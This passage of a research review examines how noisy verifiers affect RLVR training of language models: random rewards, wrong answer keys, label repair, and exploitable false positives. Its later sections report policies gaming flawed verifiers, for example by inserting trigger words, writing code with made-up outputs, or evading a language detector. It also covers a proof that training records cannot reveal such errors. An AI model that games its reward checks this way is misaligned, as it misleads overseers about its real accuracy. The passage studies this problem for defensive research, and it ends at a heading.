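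Their experiments partly fit the idea that strength matters. With clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. Chen and colleagues argue that contamination doesn't explain the gains, because the small Qwen model may also have seen the benchmark. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so the distilled model's gain could still depend on it. The two studies also disagree about the small Qwen model. Shao and colleagues found that it did improve with random rewards, though only after 100 steps.

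### Evidence of stored answers inside the model

The contamination tests did not show whether training makes Qwen retrieve stored answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for evidence of retrieval inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B by comparing the original model with versions trained on spurious rewards.

One measurement uses perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability. During Qwen's training, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while the perplexity of the full text, including the questions, rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo models. The researchers conclude that Qwen had developed a shortcut from familiar questions to stored answers while getting worse at modelling language in general. But the models they measured had trained on wrong labels, which favour particular answers, so the result doesn't show that random rewards have the same effect.

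The researchers also used path patching to find where in the network the change occurred. They copied activations from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this reproduced. Copying worked well up to layer 20 and much less well from layer 21. It also worked better for the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research had linked to stored facts, than for the attention heads. A separate measure of how much the feed-forward weights affect the output peaked at layers 21 and 22.

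The researchers infer from this that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. But patching earlier layers also restored much of the accuracy, so layers 18 to 20 stand out mainly because they come just before the drop. The location of the change also doesn't show that it is retrieval, since a better method or answer format would have to arise somewhere in the network too. Llama showed almost no recovery, but it is a weak control because it had gained little or nothing from spurious rewards.

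Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that scaled the activity of particular neurons in these layers. This reportedly raised or lowered the model's performance on contaminated benchmarks while leaving general reasoning intact, which shows that the neurons help produce the scores. The evidence for recall would be stronger if scaling the same neurons had no effect on new problems that require the same methods.

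The researchers also accept that recall doesn't explain every gain. Random, wrong and correct rewards all produced small improvements on the same questions in LiveMathBench, a benchmark with no sign of contamination. They suggest that the model had learned to present its solutions better or to use existing abilities.

Recall of stored answers could explain what the model gained, but not how a random reward led to the gain. A random reward doesn't favour stored answers over others, so something else, such as clipping or chance, has to move the model towards them.

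### Same answers and rewards, different models

Mao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the starting model. They used two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2 7B. One came from the end of pre-training, which mostly uses text from the web, after 3,896 billion tokens. The other came from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, which adds a selected mixture of high-quality and task-focused data.

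Each of the two checkpoints wrote answers to synthetic arithmetic word problems, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers, with the same rewards. They repeated every combination of checkpoint and answer set 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
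|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoint | Pre-training | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pre-training | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the other learner from both sets of answers. Chen and colleagues' formula can't explain this, because both learners received the same number of misplaced rewards. The formula could still help explain why the source of the answers mattered.

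The 80.0% result is striking because the answers came from a model that was right only 2.5% of the time, but only one of the 16 runs reached it. The 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, or 72 in total, and the best run accounts for 66.5 of those. The other 15 gained an average of about 0.4 points. The gains were less concentrated with the mid-training checkpoint's own answers, where leaving out the best run would lower the mean gain only from 13.7 to about 11.7 points.

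Picking the best run also requires checking answers against a key, which brings back the information that random rewards leave out. Mao and colleagues' proof covers training in which correctness affects no choice, including the choice of run, and they define their target quantity as an average over runs. The relevant evidence is therefore the mean gains of 4.5 and 13.7 points. The 80.0% shows that random updates can produce a good solver, but not that random rewards usually do.

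Even a positive mean change in accuracy can arise partly from a low starting point. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so if random updates scatter the runs widely, a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. This would still show that the mid-training checkpoint is easier to improve, but it could happen without the updates favouring good answers.

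### Training on meaningless questions

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One version kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. The other contained only random tokens. They used each version to train a checkpoint taken 50 billion tokens into mid-training, with random rewards and 32 seeds.

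The model started at 20.5% on real problems. With the instruction, the best of many runs finished at 68.5%. Without it, every recorded score was between 14.5% and 23%. The best run is a poor guide to a typical one, but the comparison is still informative because both versions had the same number of attempts and only one produced a large gain.

Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the model can't have improved by learning or recalling solutions to its training questions. Presumably it practised responding to a maths instruction, and some random updates made a useful way of responding more common. Mao and colleagues report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also cite Clay and colleagues (2026), who found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were maths problems, but improved its performance on MATH only a little when the prompts were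 general conversations.

The improvement may be shallow, since Mao and colleagues accept that the model may only have learned to produce correct answers more reliably. They suggest measuring pass@k and testing whether the model answers different versions of the same question consistently.

### Three stages of training

To find out when this response develops, Mao and colleagues trained checkpoints from throughout OLMo-2's development on the arithmetic problems, using four seeds with correct rewards and eight with random ones. This time, each model learned from its own answers. The table shows the mean gains, in percentage points, for a typical checkpoint from each of the three stages they describe. The second checkpoint started at 2.5% accuracy and the third at 13.5%.

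| Stage | Checkpoint | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens into pre-training | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Receptive | End of pre-training | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | Large | +26.8 |

Individual runs again tended to improve either a lot or hardly at all, which the mean gain of 26.8 points obscures. Four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have ended, on average, within about 6 points of where they started.

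The third stage is also less stable than its name suggests. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 points at only three. Gains from random rewards did not increase steadily with more mid-training. The evidence for the second stage is much stronger. By the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% to at least 61.5% in every run.

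Mao and colleagues call the potential for improvement *reachability* and measure it by the average gain that a given training method and budget produce. It is a useful description, but explaining a model's gain from random rewards by its high reachability would be circular. An explanation needs some other property of the model that predicts the gain. One hint is that supervised training on solutions with the numbers masked also worked best at later checkpoints, which suggests that the change isn't specific to GRPO.

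### Comparing the explanations

Each explanation makes a prediction that at least one experiment contradicts or that the explanation can't account for in full.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping bias | Existing habits grow stronger, and the average gain disappears without clipping | Chen and colleagues' gains without clipping |
| Less damage to stronger models | Gains increase with the share of correct answers | Different gains from identical answers and rewards |
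| Stored answers | Gains appear only on problems the model has seen | OLMo-2's gains on synthetic arithmetic |
| Starting model and prompt | Gains depend on the checkpoint and on cues about the task | Large swings between mid-training checkpoints |

Some of these explanations are compatible. Clipping could give undirected updates a direction, while the starting model determines which existing behaviors they can strengthen. For Qwen on MATH-500, the updates might strengthen recall of memorized answers, a habit of writing code or the use of a readable format. OLMo-2's arithmetic gains are hard to attribute to memorized answers because the problems were generated from templates, although some could still have appeared in its training data.

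The two studies directly contradict each other on clipping, and too few runs may be the reason. If Qwen's results were as scattered as OLMo-2's, with half the runs gaining 50 points and half gaining nothing, the standard deviation would be 25 points. A comparison of six clipped runs with six unclipped ones would then have a margin of error of nearly 30 points, so two careful teams could easily reach opposite conclusions. Qwen's results may vary less, but the unclipped runs in both studies varied a lot.

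Gupta and Joshi point out that the studies also differ in their prompts, clipping and models. They conclude, for the theory of noisy rewards, that a model's existing tendencies can override the effect predicted from J. Interconnects warns that ordinary software faults matter too, because a buggy verifier can push a model towards whatever the training code happens to favour, such as longer answers.

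## What happens when the answer key is wrong?

A wrong label favours the same answer every time, unlike random rewards, which favour no particular answer and whose effects largely cancel out. Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers to a problem are correct, 30% match an incorrect reference answer, and 50% are wrong in other ways. The checker rejects every correct answer and accepts 30 of every 80 wrong ones, so J on this problem is −0.375. If five answers in a group of 16 rollouts match the reference, each of the five gets an advantage of +1.48, and the rest, including any correct answers, get −0.67.

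Random reward flips can average out when a problem comes up again, but a wrong label produces the same error on every pass through the data, so repetition reinforces it. Zhu and Kang therefore doubt that Lv and colleagues' experiment, in which a model tolerated flips on 40% of questions, is a good guide to practice. Real checkers mostly follow fixed rules, and errors in an answer key depend on the question.

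The single-problem theory predicts failure on a problem with a negative J, but it can't predict how much that failure lowers performance on new problems, which is what benchmarks measure.

### Correct answers among the "wrong" labels

In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training a model on labels chosen as wrong raised its MATH-500 score by 24.1 points, only 5 points less than training on correct labels did. Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 of these labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had rejected a correct answer because it was written in a different form.

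They then screened the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a rule checker compared the label with that list. If the label matched none of them, GPT-5 judged whether it was a valid answer written differently. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of the results by hand, revised the judge's instructions to cover its mistakes, and repeated the process with a new sample. The final sample of 100 contained no errors, so the judge's error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

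The screening removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. Incomplete answer keys accounted for 9.0 percentage points of that 16.4%, and failures to recognise equivalent answers accounted for the other 7.4.

The 16.4% figure is hard to reconcile with the first sample. If it were the true share, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1% of the time. The first sample may have been unrepresentative by chance, or the screening may have missed some correct labels. If the screening did miss some, the experiments on the cleaned set understate the harm that wrong labels do.

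### Training on labels that are really wrong

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 600 steps, or about three passes through the data. When trained only on wrong labels, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC than a model trained on clean labels. It also scored 1.2 to 5.6 points lower than a model rewarded just for putting something in the answer box.

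The gap on MATH-500 is almost twice the 5 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Zhu and Kang attribute the difference mainly to the correct labels in the earlier data, but none of the runs they compare used the original, uncleaned set. Their results at different noise levels suggest the cleaning explains only part of the difference. The average loss over five benchmarks rose from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%, or about 0.9 points for each additional 10%. At that rate, removing the 16.4% of labels that were correct would widen the gap by about 1.5 points.

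Longer training may explain much of the rest. The model trained on wrong labels peaked at around step 200 and then got worse, while the one trained on clean labels kept improving until about step 600. Shao and colleagues reported scores after 300 steps. At 64 problems per step, the first pass through the data ends at step 200, so the decline began when the model started seeing the same wrong labels a second time. This fits the idea that repetition entrenches errors, although the timing could be a coincidence.

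The model easily matched the wrong labels because they came from its own mistakes. Its average reward was 149% higher than with clean labels, and its entropy was 9% lower. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model earns rewards for answers it already favours and stops exploring others. Its responses also became shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME, compared with 1,343 after training on clean labels. Zhu and Kang take this as a sign of weaker reasoning, but length measures reasoning only indirectly.

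Random labels did far more damage than wrong labels taken from the model's own attempts. With random whole numbers as the reference answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though Zhu and Kang stopped training early. A likely reason is that each of the rare accidental matches strongly reinforced an answer that had nothing to do with solving the problem, while the model's own wrong answers at least came from trying to solve it.

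### How destructive is the loss?

Averaged over the benchmarks, the model trained entirely on wrong labels had a slightly higher pass@1 than the untrained model, but with more than one attempt per problem it scored up to 6.1 points lower. On AIME and AMC, the untrained model was ahead at nearly every number of attempts. Training on clean labels raised pass@k, to between 4.6 and 16.6 points above any of the alternatives.

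The small gain in pass@1 is weak evidence in favour of the wrong labels, because a format reward produced a larger gain. The model may have benefited from learning to box its answers but been harmed by training on wrong ones. Compared with the format reward, a key that is entirely wrong can fairly be called "destructive". The word is too strong for a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise, although Zhu and Kang found no noise level at which wrong labels were harmless.

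Developers rarely train on an answer key with no correct answers, so the accuracy lost at intermediate noise levels matters more to them. Zhu and Kang tested whether five published changes to GRPO could recover that accuracy when half of the labels were wrong.

| Method | Main change to GRPO |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Skips the division by the standard deviation |
| PGFC | Applies Cai and colleagues' forward correction |
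| DAPO | Raises the upper clipping limit and discards groups with equal rewards |
| TIS | Adds to DAPO a correction for differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model |
| SAPO | Replaces the fixed clipping limits with adaptive ones |

None of the five improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and none raised pass@k. They finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind plain GRPO with clean labels. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a summary from the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs, where Kang also works, adds that on AIME and AMC all five did about as well as a format reward or worse. On these harder problems, training with a half-correct answer key therefore helped no more than checking only for an answer box.

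Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rate, but the correction only shifts the rewards, so an answer that matches a wrong label still gets the higher reward. El Mansouri and colleagues state a similar limit for their method. It assumes that J is positive and in practice uses one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, but J is zero or negative on a mislabelled problem.

The test was less informative about clipping because Zhu and Kang's listed settings appear to give one update per batch of answers. Clipping would then have almost no effect, whichever clipping rule the method used.

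### Human errors in database queries

Labels taken from a model's own mistakes may be unusually harmful, so Zhu and Kang also studied errors made by people. They used BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in ordinary language with SQL database queries. The model writes a query for each question and earns a reward if its query returns the same result as the reference query.

They checked 600 randomly chosen training examples by hand and corrected the 372 (62%) that had errors. One researcher proposed each correction, a second checked it, and a third settled disagreements. They then trained five models on the original examples and on the corrected ones. They tested the models on 498 BIRD questions that a separate group, Arcwise, had already checked, correcting 161 of them.

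The models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. With the forward correction, set to a noise rate of 62%, they were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate, and one model, GPT-OSS-120B, did much worse than it did with plain GRPO.

This is strong evidence that wrong labels matter outside artificial tests. The errors were real, and the models had 32 to 685 billion parameters and came from four developers, whereas most research on bad rewards uses small Qwen models. However, many errors in BIRD come from ambiguous questions. Corrected examples may also teach a model how to interpret such questions, and the corrected test may favour the same interpretations. Part of the difference could come from learning conventions that the original examples did not follow.

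### When does a wrong label take effect?

A wrong label influences training only if the policy produces an answer that matches it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label *active* if the policy can produce the matching answer and *inactive* if it can't. An active label reinforces a mistake, while an inactive one gives every rollout a reward of zero, which wastes computing time but shouldn't mislead the policy.

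They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. For inactive labels, they used text that the model was very unlikely to write. For active ones, they took a wrong answer from the model's current rollouts, so at least one rollout always matched the label.

With half of the labels wrong, the model at first improved about as quickly on the mislabelled problems as on the others, but it later fell behind on the mislabelled ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the early progress to the model's parameters being shared across all problems. Training on correctly labelled problems teaches the model methods that also work on mislabelled ones, and for a while this benefit outweighs the effect of the wrong rewards.

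Their theory turns this into a threshold. Let w be the share of wrong labels, let G_c and G_n be the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and let γ measure how much practice on the first kind helps with the second. The correct answer to a mislabelled problem gains on the wrong label as long as γ(1 − w)G_c is greater than wG_n. The two are equal at

$$w_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

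If the advantages are equally large and the effect of practice carries over fully (γ = 1), the threshold is 50%. If only half of the effect carries over, the threshold falls to 33%. The theory also assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label, so it doesn't cover problems where the wrong label is initially the model's most likely answer.

### Repairing labels during training

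If correct answers emerge on mislabelled problems, the training software could use them to fix the answer key. Yang and colleagues' method for doing this, Online Label Refinement, keeps the original labels for the first five passes through the data. On each pass, it records the most common of the eight answers to every problem and the share of rollouts that gave it.

After that, it replaces a label with the current most common answer if the share has been growing by more than 0.05 per pass, according to a straight line fitted to its history, and if that answer has been the most common on the most passes so far. For example, if the same answer appears in 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 of the eight rollouts on six successive passes, the slope is 0.079 and the answer becomes the new label. An answer that appears in seven of the eight rollouts on every pass has a slope of zero, so the original label stays.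 The method therefore can't repair a label if the model has confidently given the right answer from the start.

The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

| Wrong labels | Inactive, no repair | Inactive, repaired | Active, no repair | Active, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
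| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Repair raised scores at every noise level, by an average of 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones. When half of the labels were wrong and active, more than 90% of the answers that met both conditions were correct. Dropping either condition lowered that figure by about 20 points. Scores on three benchmarks outside mathematics also rose, by averages of 3.3 and 4.6 points.

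Methods designed for mislabelled data in ordinary classification did much worse. One trains on the examples with the smallest loss, on the theory that a model fits correct labels first. In the test with 50% active noise, it cut the average from 35.5% to 18.1%. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all the answers to a problem got the same reward, so the method selected problems from which the model could learn nothing.

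The gain from repair depends heavily on one setting, the required slope. At 50% active noise, the score was 41.9% with a slope of 0.05, but 35.4% with 0.025 and 36.8% with 0.075. The average gain over the five other slopes tested was only 1.1 points, compared with 6.4 at 0.05. Yang and colleagues don't explain why performance peaks so sharply at one value, and picking the best of several runs by its benchmark scores tends to exaggerate an effect. Two other models, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, gained only 0.3 to 1.2 points at the same noise level.

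The results without repair are uneven too. In a larger experiment with 4,000 problems, half of them with inactive labels, the model averaged 40.5%. In the smaller experiment with 10% inactive labels, it averaged 44.5% after training on only 720 correct labels. If inactive labels only wasted rollouts, the larger experiment's 2,000 correct labels should have been at least as useful, given enough training. Either inactive labels do some other harm or scores vary by several points between runs.

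*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later framework from much of the same team. It repeats these gains but isn't an independent replication. Its stricter repair rule replaces a label only if the new answer passes fixed reliability thresholds and beats the existing label by a set margin. The software applies accepted changes between rounds of training and records them so that developers can check them.

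The framework also includes a test of deleting doubtful examples from a medical assistant's training data, where the scoring rubrics were sometimes ambiguous. The researchers removed the 28% of examples on which the model's reward had not risen between two passes. On an index where the untrained model scores 100, training on the remaining examples reached 102.7 and training on the full set reached 104.6, so the deleted examples apparently helped more than they hurt.

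### Do the two studies conflict?

Zhu and Kang conclude that changes to the algorithm can't make up for wrong labels, while Yang and colleagues report that their method often can, at least partly. These findings are compatible because the five changes Zhu and Kang tested all leave the wrong answers in the key, while Yang and colleagues' label repair replaces some of them.

Yang and colleagues' runs without repair also support the claim that wrong labels harm training. At 10% noise, their model scored 6.3 points lower with active labels than with inactive ones, a bigger loss than the 1.5 points Zhu and Kang found at the same level. At 90% noise, the model trained on active labels ended below its starting point, whereas Zhu and Kang's model stayed slightly above its own on pass@1 even with no correct labels. Both differences probably arise partly because Yang and colleagues picked each active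 label from the current rollouts, so it always had a match. A fixed wrong label has no effect in groups where the policy doesn't produce it.

Fixed labels could be harder to repair, however. Those in Zhu and Kang's data were originally the model's most common answers, so a majority vote would at first confirm the mistake. If every label is wrong, the model also has no correctly labelled problems from which to learn better methods that it could apply to the rest. Repair is more likely to work when half of the labels are correct, but neither team tested it on a mixture of correct labels and the model's most common wrong answers.

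## What happens when the model can learn to trigger the verifier's mistakes?

An exploitable false positive can work on every problem, whereas a wrong label rewards only one wrong answer to one problem. A policy that learns to trigger such a false positive can therefore earn full reward without solving anything. The damage from this exploitation ranges from too small to measure to the loss of nearly all the model's ability, and the verifier's error rate before training is a poor predictor of how severe it will be.

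### Errors planted in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues used an arithmetic task so that they could add any error to a perfect verifier and still track the policy's true accuracy. Each problem was a chain of three to six decimal numbers to add or subtract. The two main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and the team set the difficulty so that both started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with clean rewards. They trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four rollouts per problem.

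Some of the planted errors were random. Others made the verifier reject correct answers depending on whether the response contained the LaTeX command that displays a formula on its own line. The rest made it accept wrong answers that were close to the right one or that came with a keyword. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
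|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the LaTeX command | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the LaTeX command | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9% | 50.8% |
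| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The team distinguishes four outcomes. Training is *ideal* if the verifier makes almost no errors. It is *delayed* if true accuracy lags behind clean training but eventually reaches a similar level. In a *plateau*, accuracy rises but settles at a lower level, and in a *collapse* it falls, often to near zero.

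False negatives only delayed Qwen's learning, and it finished within 1.5 points of the clean run. The result is less clear for OLMo, which lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random and 8.9 points under one of the format rules. Egashira and colleagues count these losses as delays too. OLMo might have caught up with more training, but it had not after 500 steps.

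A policy can often avoid a systematic false negative by changing how it writes. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first hardly any correct answer earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Accuracy then improved, but later than usual. This works only if the policy can produce some correct answers that the verifier accepts, so the policy would learn nothing from problems in a subject where the verifier rejected every answer.

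### Why one trigger stalls training and another ruins it

When the verifier tolerated approximate answers, it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers by about step 50. Most groups then contained four equal rewards, so every advantage in those groups was zero and learning stalled. Accuracy didn't collapse, because getting close to the right answer still requires mostly correct arithmetic.

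The keyword "Certainly" had a similar effect. The policy learned to open with the word and then did its usual step-by-step working, most of it correct. With "python", the policy replaced this working with code and made up the code's output. The verifier ended up accepting almost everything in both cases, so the difference in accuracy came from the behaviour that accompanied each keyword.

The plateau mostly reduced Qwen's reliability. After training with "Certainly", it solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training and only 4.0% after training with "python".

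To measure whether a trigger comes with good or bad work, Egashira and colleagues define its *conditional advantage*. They calculate the advantages a perfect verifier would give, A\*, and average them over the set S of responses that contain the trigger t:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i)$$

For example, in the earlier group with two correct answers out of eight, the true advantages are +1.73 for correct answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. Suppose a phrase appears in two of the eight rollouts. Its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 = +0.58 if one of the two is correct, and −0.58 if both are wrong.

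Now suppose the verifier accepts every response with the phrase. The phrase spreads in both cases because it always earns the reward. In the first case, half of the responses with the phrase are correct, compared with one in six of the others. If those shares stay the same, accuracy rises from 25% to 50% as the phrase spreads to every response, then stops rising because all responses earn the same reward. In the second case, no response with the phrase is correct, so accuracy falls to zero.

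The initial frequency of the phrase also matters. Egashira and colleagues tested this on about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. For each phrase, they trained a separate model for up to 300 steps with a verifier that accepted any response containing that phrase. They describe four of the phrases in detail.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
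|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |

Both phrases with a positive conditional advantage, even the rare one, led to a plateau because the policy learned the phrase together with correct working. "Reason step by" led to a collapse in which the policy repeated the prompt, which contains those words, and never gave an answer. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "Reason step by" but was half as common, and it disappeared from the responses without doing harm.

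The two negative phrases probably competed with correct answers, which earn the same reward. With four rollouts per problem, a phrase that appears in 5.9% of rollouts is missing from about 78% of groups, compared with about 58% for a phrase that appears in 12.8%. The verifier makes no mistakes in groups without the phrase, so a rarer phrase gives the policy more chances to learn correct arithmetic before the phrase dominates its outputs.

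Gupta and Joshi summarise these results by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. That product is a useful measure of how strongly clean training would promote or suppress the phrase, but it doesn't predict how the outcomes in the table rank. Accuracy was highest when the product was slightly below zero and lower on both sides. Egashira and colleagues treat conditional advantage and initial frequency as separate factors, which fits the data better.

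Both factors are easier to use for explaining a failure than for predicting one. Measuring conditional advantage requires a perfect verifier and a list of possible triggers, and a developer who had both would use them to fix the flawed verifier.

### Why the starting error rate and J fail

The verifier looked accurate at the start with all four phrases. Even "reason step by" appeared in at most about 15% of the wrong answers, so J was at least 0.85 in every case. With random false positives and a J of only 0.5, OLMo still reached 87.4%. The rule against English had a J close to zero at the start and only delayed learning.

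Measuring J throughout training wouldn't solve the problem. A verifier whose only errors are false positives accepts every correct answer, so its J can't be negative. The theory of random errors therefore predicts that accuracy will never collapse, but it did collapse with "python".

The theory fails here because it treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be rewarded. A policy chooses a method, and the method determines both the answer and the chance of a reward. Writing "python" always earned the reward, while working step by step earned it only about 20% of the time at first. Training therefore favoured code, and the correct answers disappeared along with the step-by-step working that produced them, even though every correct answer had earned the full reward.

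A verifier that makes fewer errors can even do more damage. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted approximate answers and removed half of its accepted range, so that it tolerated errors only above the true value or only below it. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it were less accurate, especially OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided range teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate, while a symmetric range keeps its answers centred on the true value.

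The outcome also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. But when "Certainly" triggered the error, it plateaued much lower than the base models did, and when the verifier accepted approximate answers, the model usually collapsed. It could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding near misses did not push it to improve.

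Within this task, the findings are fairly robust. The main pattern held across three random seeds, with two other update rules and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Real verifiers, though, can have several weaknesses at once, and these can interact. When the team combined the rule against English with the "Certainly" trigger, OLMo collapsed completely, while Qwen was only delayed, because it answered in Chinese and so didn't use the English word.

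### How much correct feedback prevents the damage?

Egashira and colleagues next used a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Using it once every 10 steps turned a plateau into something close to a delay, but for "python" it only slowed the collapse. Preventing the collapse required using it every second step.

In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working. The flawed verifier then accepted every response, which made all advantages zero, so the policy learned only from steps that used the perfect verifier. These were one step in 10, or about 50 of the 500 steps, which explains why learning was slow but could continue.

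Making the trigger unreliable also helped. When the verifier accepted responses containing "python" only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed fully, and Qwen started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, training was almost as good as with clean rewards, because including "python" could earn at most about half of the possible reward, while correct arithmetic could earn nearly all of it.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

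Egashira and colleagues describe the outcomes but don't give a general theory. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) supply part of one in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct answer. Let p be the share of responses it accepts, which is also the average reward, and let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then p(1 − q).

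If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 60%, the reward improves by 30 points but the share of correct responses falls from 40% to 32%. At any moment, correctness is falling if

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as errors make up a larger share of accepted responses, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses.

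As in Rad and colleagues' fuller model, an accepted error can displace a correct answer that earns the same reward. In the simplest case, a problem has one correct answer with probability p_G, one wrong answer that the verifier accepts with probability p_H, and one that it rejects. If each answer has its own adjustable score, training changes the odds between the accepted error and the correct answer at the rate

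$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=(1-p)(p_H-p_G)$$

When the verifier accepts both the correct answer and an error, whichever starts out more likely gains on the other, because the policy samples it more often and training reinforces it more often. Suppose the accepted error has a probability of 30% and the correct answer 10%. Both gain at first by taking probability from a third answer, which the verifier rejects. Once the rejected answer has almost disappeared, the accepted error can grow only by taking probability from the correct one. Reward and accuracy therefore rise together early on, and a developer who stops checking accuracy then will miss its later decline.

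In a neural network, all responses share the same parameters, so the condition is more complicated. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a parameter change most quickly raises the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. The share of accepted errors grows if

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The second term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors tend to reinforce themselves. The first term measures a side effect of learning to favour correct responses over rejected ones. It is positive if the same changes also favour accepted errors over correct responses. If it is negative enough, it outweighs the second term and the share of accepted errors shrinks.

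Moya and colleagues saw these patterns in simulations of simple one-step decision problems. When 10% of accepted responses were errors at the start, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. These thresholds are specific to the simulations and do not show what error rates are safe elsewhere.

### Why the training record can't reveal the errors

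Moya and colleagues prove that no method can be guaranteed to detect this problem from the training data without outside knowledge of which answers are correct. They compare two hypothetical worlds with the same model, prompts and verifier. Every accepted response is correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. Because training depends only on the verifier's verdicts, it runs identically in both worlds and leaves the same record of responses, rewards and parameter updates. Any detector that uses only this record must raise an alarm equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

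Knowing that the verifier makes errors doesn't show which accepted responses are wrong. For any accepted response, the record is consistent with a scenario in which a given monitor misjudges that response at least half of the time. Updates based on the record alone have the same limitation, because an update meant to suppress errors could suppress correct answers instead, and the record can't rule this out. The KL penalty doesn't use information about correctness either, so it can't guarantee that the problem is fixed.

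These results rule out guarantees, but some monitors could still be useful. A person reading the responses would soon notice the "python" trick if they knew that code can't produce an output unless something runs it. They would be using knowledge of the task that the record doesn't contain.

### Correcting training with audits

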